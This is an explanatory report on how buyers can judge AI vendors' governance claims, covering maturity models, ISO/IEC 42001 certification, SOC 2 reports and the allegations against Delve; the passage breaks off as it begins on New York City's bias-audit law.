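There appears to be no published evidence that companies with higher AI governance scores cause less harm. Naik and colleagues found no independent validation of the existing maturity models for individual agents. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (2026) describes its model for managing staff's use of their own AI tools as "directional and parameterized rather than empirical". *Evolving AI Risk Management* (2024), which builds a maturity model on the NIST framework, acknowledges that a company could find ways to look mature while doing badly on harm, because the model covers processes and not, for example, how fair a system is.

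There is more research on profits, but it is weak. *Grow Enterprise AI Maturity for Bottom-Line Impact* (Woerner, 2025) reports a survey of 152 enterprises. Those at the lowest of four stages had profits 15.1 percentage points below their industry's average, and those at the highest had profits 9.9 points above it. But each enterprise's stage was based on a measure of how effectively it used AI to improve operations, customer experience and its wider business network, so a link with profit is unsurprising. Successful companies may also have more money to spend on AI. Cisco's *Realizing the Value of AI* (2025) similarly finds that Pacesetters are 50% more likely to report measurable value from AI, but it relies on companies' own accounts of both their readiness and their results.

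Research on older maturity models suggests caution too. Of the 64 publications on digital maturity that Thordsen and Bick reviewed, nine claimed evidence of a direct link with business performance, and six of those came from consultancies. One reported that the most mature companies were 26% more profitable than their competitors, but its methods were too opaque for others to check. *Business process maturity models*, a review of 61 studies, found little evidence that such models were valid or useful. However, Thordsen and Bick cite several studies that link mature business processes to better performance.

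Hospitals offer a closer parallel to safety, because researchers can compare digital maturity scores with what happened to patients. *Assessing the Relationship between Hospital Process Digitalization and Hospital Quality* describes an English study that found no significant link with deaths, complications or emergency readmissions. Higher scores were associated with more harm-free care, but also with more long stays. A second study found no significant link between another maturity scale and a composite of 542 quality indicators. In the United States, *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services to populations* cites an association between advanced digital maturity and better quality and safety. *Digital Maturity as a Predictor of Quality and Safety Outcomes* explains that American hospitals assess themselves online, but a team visits those that claim the top two levels.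 These visits might make the top levels more informative. The association might also arise because richer hospitals have both better computers and better care.

A similar study of AI would have to score many companies and then count harmful incidents over the following years. Counting reported incidents could mislead, because a company with good monitoring will find more of its own failures. The CV-screening firm, which scored 1 for monitoring, might report none. Researchers would need an independent measure of harm, such as the same bias test run on every company's tool.

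### When a diagnosis becomes a sales document

A score can be useful inside a company even if it doesn't predict anything. The questions can prompt managers to discuss a subject they have neglected, a benefit Thordsen and Bick list among the main arguments for maturity models. DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026) summarises 65 responses to its draft, and respondents generally found several of the questions helpful for spotting gaps in their own processes. Repeating an assessment with the same questions and assessor can also show whether the gaps are closing. The main risk for the buyer is paying for unnecessary work, especially if the assessor also sells services to fix the gaps.

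This use depends on honest answers. An engineer who admits to skipping tests helps the company if the admission leads to a repair, but may lose it a contract if a customer sees the score. In the essay *Maturity Model*, the software developer Martin Fowler advises assessors never to publicise a level outside the group they are working with, because rewarding a high level ruins it as a source of information.

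A self-assessed score can be wrong and stay uncorrected, as a case from American defence cybersecurity shows. Defence contractors score themselves against 110 required cybersecurity controls, on a scale from −203 to 110, and report the result to the Department of Defense. In January 2021 the contractor MORSECORP reported 104. According to its 2025 settlement with the Department of Justice, it hired a consultant for a gap analysis in May 2022, and two months later the consultant put the score at −142. The company left the old score in the government's system until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million to settle fraud allegations (Department of Justice, *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*).

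MORSECORP is an extreme case, but other contractors also doubt their scores. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) reports on a survey of 302 contractors for the compliance company CyberSheath. The average self-reported score rose from 33 in 2025 to 51 in 2026, while the share of contractors who were very or extremely confident in their score's accuracy fell from 89% to 65%. Some contractors may be inflating their scores, while others may have improved their security and learned how much the rules demand, which would also reduce their confidence. In July 2026, according to the same article, the Trump administration suspended a planned requirement for independent assessments.

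In Britain, DSIT proposed a similar arrangement for AI, which would have required companies that sell AI to the government to complete its self-assessment. Most respondents thought this would encourage good practice but noted that somebody would have to audit the answers. In February 2026, DSIT announced that it would neither publish the self-assessment nor require it in procurement, because it had concluded that one questionnaire could not suit companies of such different sizes and roles. It plans to provide simpler guidance for small businesses.

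A customer who receives a maturity score can ask for the evidence behind the parts relevant to its decision. An employer choosing a CV-screening tool would learn more from the latest bias-test report than from an overall score of 3.2. It could also ask which gaps the assessor found and request proof that the vendor has closed them. But if every customer demands the full gap analysis, the vendor has a reason to commission a less critical one next year.

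## Certifying a company's AI management system

Once a company has closed the gaps that a readiness assessment found, it can hire a certifier to confirm that its practices meet a published standard. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. A certificate under it covers the company's AI management system, not its AI products. European standards bodies adopted the text without changes in March 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*. The EU's AI Act has separate rules on quality systems.

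### What the standard requires

India has also adopted the text unchanged, as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024). The standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI products. The table shows what its main requirements would mean for the CV-screening firm.

| Requirement | What the firm must do | What the firm decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy | Adopt a policy that commits it to meeting applicable requirements and improving its management system | Its principles, and how strict they are |
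| Risk assessment | Set criteria for acceptable risk, then assess risks with a method designed to give consistent results | How much risk is acceptable |
| Impact assessment | Work out what the tool, including its foreseeable misuse, could do to applicants and to society | Whether outsiders see the result |
| Controls | Choose controls, compare them with a list of 38 in the standard and justify any it leaves out | Which controls it needs and how they work |
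| Internal audit | Check at planned intervals that staff follow the standard and the firm's own rules | How often, and who does it |
| Management review | Have senior managers examine audit results, monitoring and failures | How often, and what to change |

The most important entry in the last column is the level of acceptable risk. Like the NIST framework, the standard sets no limit, so a CV-screening firm could obtain a certificate whether it accepts a gap of two percentage points between groups or twenty. An auditor could object to the twenty-point limit if it contradicted the firm's own policy or a legal requirement the firm had undertaken to meet. Otherwise the firm's managers set the limit, and they also approve the risk that remains after the controls are in place.

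ISO/IEC 42001 applies to hospitals, banks and ten-person software companies, so it could hardly set one limit for all of them. Canada's accreditation body, the Standards Council of Canada, ran a pilot before the standard came out and concluded that it is "intentionally general" and that certifiers should combine it with sector schemes in higher-risk settings (Sartoretto, 2025, *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*). Such schemes add testable criteria and sampling rules, as they already do in food safety. A scheme for hiring tools could, for example, specify the bias test and the largest gap between groups that a certified firm may accept.

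Of the 38 controls, 25 require the company to "document" something, such as its data sources, its design process or its plan for telling users about incidents. The control on testing requires the company to define its tests and specify criteria for using them, but the company chooses both the tests and the pass mark. Other controls require the company to do more than write a document, for instance to give outsiders a way to report harm and to ensure that its data meet its own quality requirements. The main text also requires the company to put its chosen controls into practice, monitor whether they work and consider corrections when they do not.

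### From application to certificate

The CV-screening firm starts by choosing a scope. If it also sells a chatbot that answers applicants' questions, it could apply for a certificate that covers the chatbot alone. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced a certificate in November 2024 that covered four named AI services. Pinpoint (2025), a hiring-software company, included its work as both a provider and a user of AI in its scope. The certifier must ensure the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The firm can therefore leave out a whole product, but it should not be able to certify the screening tool without including the tool's bias testing.

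The firm then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has chosen and explains why it included those and excluded others. Because the firm does not train models, it might exclude some controls on development data. An auditor could accept that but still ask where the CVs in the bias test came from.

Certifiers audit in two stages, under rules quoted in NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form that India's accreditation body uses. In stage 1, the auditors read the documents that describe the management system, including the risk assessment, and judge whether the firm is ready for the full audit in stage 2. They also tell the firm about any weaknesses that could count against it in that audit, so the firm can fix them beforehand.

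In stage 2, the auditors check whether the system works in practice and whether the firm follows its own policies and procedures. They interview staff, watch people work and examine a sample of records. The firm knows the dates in advance and can object to a particular auditor. At the closing meeting, the auditors must tell the firm that they saw only a sample and that their findings are therefore uncertain.

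An auditor who samples the firm's releases might find one with no bias test. This is a nonconformity, a failure to meet a requirement. The auditor records the evidence but must not suggest the cause or the solution, since that would be consulting. What happens next depends on how serious the failure is:

- A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results. The certifier must verify that the firm has corrected it before granting a certificate. If it cannot do so within six months of stage 2, it has to repeat that stage.
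- For a minor nonconformity, the certifier only has to accept the firm's plan for correcting it.

If the auditor treats the missing test as an isolated lapse, the firm could receive its certificate before it has fixed the problem. The certificate need not mention the problem, so a customer would have to ask for the audit report to learn about it. Someone who did not take part in the audit makes the final decision on certification.

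Certification is designed to bring companies up to the standard as well as to reject those that don't meet it. A firm that fails can correct its mistakes and continue, and certifiers rarely publish how many applicants give up, so a customer cannot work out how often a badly run company gets certified. But customers benefit when a firm starts testing every release because an auditor found that it wasn't doing so, even if no applicant ever fails.

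A first certificate can be based on a short record. Pinpoint started planning in the second quarter of 2025, did most of the work that summer and was describing its certification by the end of the year. Its auditors could have sampled only a few months of records from the new system.

The certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once in each calendar year for a surveillance audit, which can be narrower than the original audit but must cover internal audits, complaints, earlier nonconformities and changes. AWS reported that its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, produced no findings. Before the certificate expires, the certifier audits the whole system again. It can also visit at short notice after a complaint, and it must suspend the certificate if the company seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements.

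Between visits, the company has to report anything that may affect the management system's ability to meet the standard. The examples in the rules include a new owner, the departure of key managers and major changes to processes, but not a new prompt or a new version of the underlying model, either of which could change who gets an interview. The CV-screening firm could change its tool every week between annual audits without telling the certifier, as long as it followed its own procedure for changes.

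### Who checks the certifier

An employer that relies on the certificate is also trusting the certifier. Certifiers are assessed by accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom and the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States. Both apply ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifiers of management systems. In July 2025, ISO and the IEC added rules for certifiers of AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42006, which ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* page lists among its accreditation requirements.

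*ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (iTeh Standards, 2025) covers three common worries about auditors, including conflict of interest. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits under another name. It may check whether a client is ready for certification, but only if it gives no advice and does not use the check to shorten the audit.

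Before the audit, the certifier also asks whether the client will withhold any confidential material, such as source code, raw data or records of how well controls work. If the certifier cannot audit the system properly without that material, the audit cannot go ahead until the client provides access. This rule gives auditors a reason to look beyond policies, but it does not require them to rerun tests, and a certifier may decide that it does not need the source code.

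An auditor of AI management systems needs at least four years of work experience in information technology or data protection, including one year related to AI, and at least 24 hours of relevant training. The audit team must know about bias, data quality and impact assessment, and must be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the part of the management system that failed. An auditor with one year of AI experience may notice that a bias test is missing, but perhaps not that a test is badly designed. The team can bring in a technical expert, but the expert cannot act as an auditor. For a transition period, the standard lets team leaders count information-security audits in place of AI ones, evidently in expectation of a shortage of experienced people.

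Accreditation begins with documents. On NABCB's form, the certifier lists the procedure that meets each clause, and an assessor marks each entry "yes" or "no" and adds comments. Accreditation bodies then watch auditors at work. In September 2025, UKAS was observing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. Seven certifiers were close to accreditation, and another 12 had applied. By March 2026, BSI held accreditation from UKAS, ANAB and the Dutch accreditation body (BSI, 2026). Observers can see whether auditors ask good questions, but auditors may be more careful while being observed.

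A certifier can also sell certificates without being accredited. Jose Costa of MHM Advisory, the first certifier to receive Canadian accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, warned about cheap unaccredited certificates in Sartoretto's article. His company competes with the firms that sell them, but it is true that nobody has independently checked an unaccredited certifier. A customer can look the certifier up in the accreditation body's directory and check that the entry covers ISO/IEC 42001, since a certifier may be accredited only for other standards.

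There appears to be no reliable worldwide count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a certifier's summary of the annual figures, lists 1,474,118 certificates for quality management (ISO 9001), 676,232 for environmental management (ISO 14001) and 96,709 for information security (ISO/IEC 27001), but gives no figure for AI. Few certifiers were accredited for AI at that point, and some accreditation bodies have still accredited only a few. The joint body for Australia and New Zealand had accredited four by September 2026, according to Lagonsin's *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (2026).

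### What a certificate tells an employer

Certificates are short, and most of the information is in the scope. LL-C's *Certificate* (2026) for Auditdata, a Danish company, covers the use of AI to support the development, operation and improvement of its products, as well as its use in consulting and internal processes. This could mean AI tools that its staff use, AI features inside its products, or both. The certificate runs from 9 April 2026 to 8 April 2029 and refers to version 02 of the statement of applicability, dated 12 March 2026. The auditors finished their site visit three weeks later, so they had little time to observe any control that was new in version 02.

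LL-C's certificate also states, as ISO/IEC 42006 requires, that it "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services". Auditdata may therefore advertise that its management system is certified, but it may not put a mark on its software that suggests the software itself is certified.

Citation ISO Certification's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for StaffCircle, a British company, predates that rule and has no such sentence. It covers "the design, development, marketing, sales and support of the StaffCircle software platform" and expires after one year. It does not identify any AI system or the version of a statement of applicability. A customer would need other documents to find out which AI features the auditors considered.

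Hiring-software companies have obtained certificates too. Fountain reports that the scope of its April 2026 certificate includes Anna, an "AI Recruiter" that screens and evaluates candidates. In the same announcement, Fountain says it tests its models against fairness thresholds but gives neither the thresholds nor the results. A reader could easily conclude that the certifier had confirmed that Anna is fair. Eightfold AI (2025) is clearer, explaining that its certification is not specific to a product or model. But it announces in its headline that it achieved "all three levels" of certification. The standard has no levels, and the three are actually roles: developing AI, providing it and using other companies' AI.

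If the CV-screening firm obtained an accredited certificate covering the tool, the certifier would be stating that the firm's system for managing its work on the tool met ISO/IEC 42001 at the time of the certification decision. An employer could conclude the following from it.

| Employer's question | What the certificate supports | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Has the firm considered how the tool could harm applicants? | Yes, it has carried out an impact assessment | The assessment itself |
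| Does the firm follow its own rule on bias tests? | Partly: auditors took a sample and left no known major failure uncorrected | A full comparison of releases with tests |
| How large a gap between groups does it accept? | Nothing | Its risk criteria |
| Does the current version stay within that limit? | Nothing | The latest test report for that version |
| Is the supplier's underlying model reliable? | Only that the firm has a way of managing suppliers | Tests of the model |
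| Does the tool comply with discrimination law? | Nothing: the audit rules specify that this is not a legal compliance audit | Legal advice based on test results |

Of the four kinds of claim, the certificate supports document claims well and control claims partly. For test claims, it shows only that the firm has defined some tests, and it does not support safety claims.

### Results from quality and environmental standards

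The remaining argument for certification is the indirect one that well-managed companies may make better products. ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for long-term studies, but it shares its structure and much of its core text with ISO 9001 and ISO 14001, which researchers have studied for decades.

In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel compared California companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among surviving companies, sales, employment, payroll and average earnings grew faster at adopters. Injury rates fell slightly at adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not.

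These results are encouraging, particularly on jobs and pay, but they do not show that the companies' products improved. Matching also can't rule out that managers sought certification because they already expected to grow. The certificate may have helped by impressing customers. Ann Terlaak and Andrew King's *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (2006) followed American factories over 11 years and found that they grew after certification, especially where buyers had more trouble judging suppliers for themselves. Employers who buy CV-screening tools have much the same trouble, so an AI certificate could well win its holder business whether or not the tool improves.

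Research on ISO 14001 is closer to the question of safety, because American factories report their pollution to the government. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash's *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005) used such data to study more than 3,000 facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. Like ISO/IEC 42001, ISO 14001 sets no limit on harm, so a management standard can apparently improve results without one.

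But an average can hide large differences between certificate holders. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann's *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011) surveyed certified American facilities about how thoroughly they had implemented ISO 14001 and compared the answers with their environmental performance. Among these certified facilities, those that had implemented the standard well performed better than those that had implemented it poorly.

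The two studies are compatible. If half of the certified factories cut their emissions by 10% and the other half changed nothing, the average cut would be 5%, and a comparison with uncertified factories would show a benefit. A customer of one certified factory would still not know whether that factory had cut its emissions.

Olivier Boiral's *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007) examined nine certified organisations and found that much of their activity was ceremonial. They maintained the system largely to show that they conformed to the standard, while daily work remained separate from it. Nine cases can't show how common this is, and Boiral's earlier research on ISO 9000 found that some employees were enthusiastic while others only went through the motions.

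In *ISO Certificates as Organizational Degrees?* (2012), Boiral compared certified companies to students who cram for an exam, because some updated their documents just before the auditors arrived. AI companies could do the same when surveillance audits take place on agreed dates. An employer that wants to know whether the CV-screening firm tests its tool all year could ask for the bias-test records from a month well away from the last audit, with the automatic timestamps intact.

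## Attesting that controls operate: SOC 2 reports and the Delve case

Software companies that sell to American businesses often show customers a SOC 2 report, which is more detailed than an ISO certificate. In it, a certified public accountant (CPA) gives an opinion on the company's controls over the systems and data its customers depend on. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) introduced System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports in 2011. SOC 1 covers controls that matter for customers' financial reporting, SOC 2 covers security and related subjects, and SOC 3 is a short public version of SOC 2.

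A SOC 2 report is an attestation, not a certification. Vendors often promise "SOC 2 compliance", but examiners never use the term, according to *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, a February 2026 article in the AICPA's *Journal of Accountancy*.

### What a report contains

The company and the CPA write different parts of the report, and its value depends on keeping their work separate.

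| Part | Who writes it | What it would contain for the CV-screening firm |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's report | The CPA | The opinion, and the systems and dates it covers |
| Management's assertion | The firm | A signed statement that the description is fair and the controls worked |
| System description | The firm | How the tool works, who runs it and what the firm promises employers |
| Controls, tests and results | The firm lists its controls, and the CPA adds the tests and results | "A second engineer approves every change", how the CPA tested this, and any failures |
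| Other information (optional) | The firm | Its replies to the failures, on which the CPA gives no opinion |

The CPA judges the controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Nearly every report includes security, and the company decides whether to add any of the other four. The criteria set goals, and the company chooses how to meet them. One criterion is that a company authorises, tests and approves changes to its systems. The AICPA also provides "points of focus", which suggest what to consider under each criterion. It revised them in October 2022, and Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* stresses that nobody should be able to approve or test their own changes.

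SOC 2 reports come in two types. In a Type 1 report dated 30 June, the CPA would say whether the CV-screening firm's approval rule was suitably designed and in place on that day. In a Type 2 report for January to June, the CPA would also say whether staff followed the rule throughout those six months. Only a Type 2 report supports a control claim, because a firm could introduce the rule on 29 June and still get a good Type 1 report.

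For a Type 2 report, the CPA questions staff, watches them work, inspects records and sometimes repeats a procedure to see whether it gives the same result. Questioning takes the least effort but gives the weakest evidence, since managers may not know that engineers skip a step.

If two of the 25 changes the CPA inspects have no approval, the report lists them as an exception. A few exceptions don't necessarily change the opinion, especially if another control would have caught the mistakes. For more serious failures, the CPA can give a qualified opinion, which approves the controls except in a named respect, or an adverse opinion. An employer therefore has reason to read the test results as well as the opinion, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't include a list of exceptions.

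### What a sample of 25 can miss

Suppose the firm made 1,000 changes in six months and 5% of them bypassed approval. Each change that the CPA picks at random has a 95% chance of being a properly approved one, so the chance of seeing no exceptions in a sample of 25 is:

0.95^25 ≈ 0.28

So the CPA would have a 28% chance of reporting no exceptions even though about 50 changes went out without approval. That chance would be lower if the CPA sampled more changes or if more changes lacked approval.

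| Share of changes that bypassed approval | Chance of seeing none in a sample of 25 | Chance of seeing none in a sample of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 55% |
| 5% | 28% | 5% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 0.4% | Under 0.1% |

If the CPA finds no exceptions in a sample of 25 changes, the true exception rate could still be as high as about 11%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Such a result can rule out a firm that ignores its own rule, but not one that breaks it every few weeks.

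The calculation also assumes that the records are genuine. If somebody created the approvals afterwards, the CPA could inspect all 1,000 and find no exceptions.

### How far the criteria cover AI

The current criteria apply to AI systems as they do to any other software, but none is specific to AI. At the CV-screening firm, a CPA could test who has access to applicants' CVs, who can change the prompt and whether the firm checks on its suppliers. The examination would usually exclude the company that supplies the underlying model, and the report would only list the controls the firm expects this supplier to have.

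Processing integrity comes closest to covering the quality of the tool's decisions, since it concerns whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. But the CPA measures this against the firm's own commitments, such as a promise to give employers a recommendation within a minute. A firm that never promises equal callback rates can get a clean report on a biased tool. Some sellers of AI agents therefore pair SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a separate standard for agents.

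The AICPA is revising the criteria. In *The future of SOC reporting*, the accounting firm KPMG expects the new version to have criteria designed specifically for SOC 2 and SOC 3, a new structure, and new or enhanced considerations for AI. KPMG thinks examiners and companies should consider risks including data quality, model reliability, bias and explainability. Whether the new criteria mention bias will matter less than whether they require companies to test for it or only to consider it.

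The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board is separately revising the attestation standards, which govern how CPAs carry out such work. It took comments until 30 June 2026 and expects to adopt the changes in 2027 (Journal of Accountancy's *Auditing Standards Board proposes changes to attestation standards*). They would take effect in June 2029 (Accounting Today's *AICPA proposes changes to sustainability attestation standards*).

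### Compliance automation

A small company may have no idea how to prepare for a SOC 2 examination, and dozens of software vendors now offer to help. Their platforms usually combine three services:

- **Templates.** The customer gets the usual policies and forms, plus a list of controls.
- **Evidence collection.** The platform connects to the customer's cloud account, code repository and staff directory, and records, for example, which employees use two-step login.
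- **An introduction to an auditor.** Most vendors are not CPA firms and cannot sign an opinion, so they refer customers to accountants who can.

Automatic collection can produce better evidence than the dozens of screenshots staff used to send auditors, because a connected platform can check a setting every day rather than at one moment. Accountants interviewed by the Journal of Accountancy acknowledged this benefit, but they objected to some vendors' promises of compliance within weeks or even hours, and to the pressure these promises put on auditors. Some vendors have built networks of accounting firms, often small ones, and advertise thousands of reports a year. An auditor that gets most of its clients from one platform has a reason to keep to the platform's timetable.

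Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said some firms' reports are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it". Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, warned that fast work might reduce quality and objectivity. Both work for firms that lose business to cheaper competitors, and the vendors reply that they have made SOC 2 more accessible. But anyone with a few of the reports can check O'Brien's claim, and within weeks an anonymous writer published an attempt to check it.

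### The allegations against Delve

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve, a compliance-automation company, in 2023 after meeting as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Y Combinator, a start-up programme, accepted the company, and Insight Partners, an investment firm, led its $32 million funding round in 2025. Insight Partners' *Delve Raises $32M Series A to Build AI Agents for Compliance* said that Delve served more than 500 companies and used AI agents to spare them the "busywork".

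In late December 2025, an anonymous email told hundreds of Delve's customers that the company had exposed their audit reports through a public spreadsheet, and that the reports were fraudulent. Kaushik told customers that a document with links to draft audit reports had become public through human error. He denied that anything was wrong with the reports.

On 19 March 2026, a writer who claimed to work for one of those customers published *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), a long article on the leak that accused the company of faking compliance. DeepDelver said that Delve first asked $15,000 for a SOC 2 report, then dropped the price to $6,000 and added an ISO 27001 certification and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. According to the article, Delve later said that an automated scan was enough, and the penetration test never happened.

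According to DeepDelver, the platform also let customers publish a web page listing their security measures before they had done any work, adopt ten standard risks as their risk assessment, and accept pre-written minutes of board meetings that had not taken place. DeepDelver alleged that when employees skipped their security training, Delve marked it as complete and supplied the evidence.

The most checkable part of the article is its analysis of the leaked reports. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports and searched them for phrases from the system description, the section meant to describe the particular company. The same sentence about security software on laptops appeared in 493 reports, and a sentence with a grammatical mistake appeared in 492. This is the basis for the widely repeated claim that 493 of the 494 reports were nearly identical. The search shows only that the reports shared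 sentences, but DeepDelver also says that little varied apart from the company's name, a short description, two diagrams and a signature.

According to DeepDelver, some draft reports contained the auditor's tests, results and final opinion before the customer had described its system. All 259 Type 2 reports had the same test results. In every one, the auditor could not test how the company handled security incidents, key staff changes or the deletion of departing customers' data, because supposedly none of these events had occurred. The sentence about incidents was missing the same word in every report.

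The sampling formula shows roughly how unlikely this is. If each company had only a 5% chance of losing a customer during the period, independently of the others, the chance that none of the 259 lost one would be 0.95^259, or about 1 in 590,000. Some of the results were almost certainly false, unless they were placeholders that an auditor later replaced.

### Delve's denial

Delve said in its *Response to Misleading Claims* that it does not issue compliance reports. According to the company, its platform collects information, auditors review the evidence on a dashboard, and the customer receives a draft to edit. Independent, licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. Customers may choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network. Delve described the pre-written minutes and policies as templates that customers had to review and correct, and said that competitors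 supply them too.

Delve also argued that similar text across reports is to be expected, because many platforms let customers adopt a fixed set of controls based on the AICPA's criteria. It said that its templates came from the auditors.

This is a reasonable explanation for part of what DeepDelver found. Two small software companies that rent servers from the same cloud provider and adopt the same controls could honestly describe their security in the same words. An auditor might also reuse the wording of a test. But a standard framework cannot explain why 259 companies would have identical results, because the results depend on what happened at each company.

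The argument therefore depends on what happened between the drafts and the final reports. If auditors examined each company and rewrote the results, the leak shows only an unusual way of preparing drafts, but if they signed the drafts unchanged, their opinions had no evidence to support them. The signed reports and the auditors' working papers would show which happened.

| Subject | Allegation | Delve's answer | What both sides accept |
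|---|---|---|---|
| The leak | Delve exposed customers' confidential reports | Human error made one document public | The document was public and had links to draft reports |
| Similar text | Delve generated the reports from one master template | Standard frameworks produce overlap | Delve used templates |
| Auditors' conclusions | Delve wrote them before any auditor saw evidence | Auditors test controls and issue the final reports | Customers received drafts before the final reports |
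| Board minutes | Delve supplied fabricated evidence | It supplied templates for customers to correct | Delve supplied draft minutes |

DeepDelver, the article's anonymous author, admits that their company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate and kept quiet when Delve's software gave the company's customers false answers about security. Because these admissions count against the author, they make the account of the platform more credible. They also mean that the company shares responsibility for what it told its customers.

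### Reactions since March 2026

Some customers paid for a new examination, including LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to many AI models. Attackers had compromised the software in March, and on 26 March the news site TechCrunch reported that Delve had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification, according to TechInformed. Four days later, LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would repeat its SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 work with Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and look for independent auditors. LiteLLM later confirmed in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* that an independent auditor had validated the new report.

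In early April, Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. Kocalar described this as "parting ways", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Insight Partners took down posts about its investment and then restored the main one. Neither step is much evidence about the audit reports. A few days before the split, DeepDelver had also accused Delve of passing off another Y Combinator company's open-source software as its own. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026) quotes a leaked message in which Y Combinator's head reportedly attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust among founders.

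Delve's position shifted somewhat. Kaushik conceded that the company had grown too fast and fallen short, and Delve removed some audit firms from its network, according to Observatorio Global's *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator*, a university's summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Delve also offered customers free re-audits and penetration tests, but it did not admit to fraud. It said "We have never signed an audit report" in a statement quoted by Infinity Compliance (2026), and in a video the founders blamed "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower".

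Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, confirmed that the attack on LiteLLM had led to a breach of its own systems (Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). People whose data may have been exposed sued Mercor, and one of the suits also names Delve and LiteLLM's maker as defendants, according to ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle. The complaint cites the whistleblower's claims, but this is not new evidence for them. The plaintiffs would have to connect Delve's work to the breach, which could be difficult because a company with properly audited controls can still suffer an attack.

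As of December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled publicly on whether Delve's reports were false. The AICPA has tightened its checks on auditors. CPA firms that do this kind of work undergo peer review, in which outside accountants inspect a selection of the firm's engagements. In May 2026 the AICPA told reviewers that inspecting a single SOC 2 engagement is often not enough. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that reviewers who see warning signs may pick about five engagements led by different partners and compare the reports with one another and with the previous year's.

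If a firm's risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical across clients because it has not tailored its work to each client's risks, the reviewer should treat the engagements as "nonconforming", meaning that they materially broke professional standards. The firm may then have to change its quality procedures or let an outsider review its finished work. From 1 June, AICPA staff also planned to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews of firms with SOC 2 clients. The guidance is not a finding about Delve or its auditors, but it weakens the defence that reports are alike because they follow standard frameworks. Companies using the same framework may have similar controls, but an auditor still has to decide how to test them at each company.

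### Checks that would have exposed a false report

The simplest check, which O'Brien described and the AICPA later adopted, is to compare several of an auditor's reports. Even two would have been enough to notice the same missing word. Peer reviewers can do this easily, and so can a large employer that buys software from dozens of start-ups. A customer with only one report cannot, but has other options.

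One check is to estimate how much time the auditor could have spent on each report. If an audit firm has five examiners who each work 1,800 hours a year, and it signs 1,000 reports a year, they have nine hours per report. That is hardly enough to read the evidence for a six-month period, let alone test it. AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026) lists engagement hours as a risk factor for SOC 2 work. Customers can ask how many reports the auditor signs each year and how many people do the testing. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the cybersecurity advisory firm IANS, also suggests asking whether the auditor designed its own tests and at what stage it saw the evidence.

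A customer can also compare the report with information from other sources. If the CV-screening firm announced a new head of engineering in April, a report covering January to June should not state that no key staff changed. An employer that cancelled its contract in March would know the report was wrong if it stated that no customers had left.

None of this would catch an auditor who wrote a different false report for each client. To detect that, the customer needs original records. For example, it could pick a change from the screening tool's release notes and ask for the time-stamped approval. IANS advises companies to check their own claims in a similar way, by choosing five to ten controls at random and confirming that current evidence exists for each.

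Requests of this kind caused trouble for DeepDelver's company well before the article appeared. Quite a few of its large customers only confirmed that it had a report and never opened it. Others asked for the penetration test and the latest risk assessment. The company had no penetration test, and its risk assessment was the platform's standard one. It lost several deals while it tried to do the work properly.

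## Mandatory bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are voluntary, but New York City requires one kind of AI audit. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (New York City Council, 2021) forbids employers to use certain hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The audit must include figures on how the tool treats different groups of applicants, so it supports a test claim about the product itself.

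### Who needs an audit

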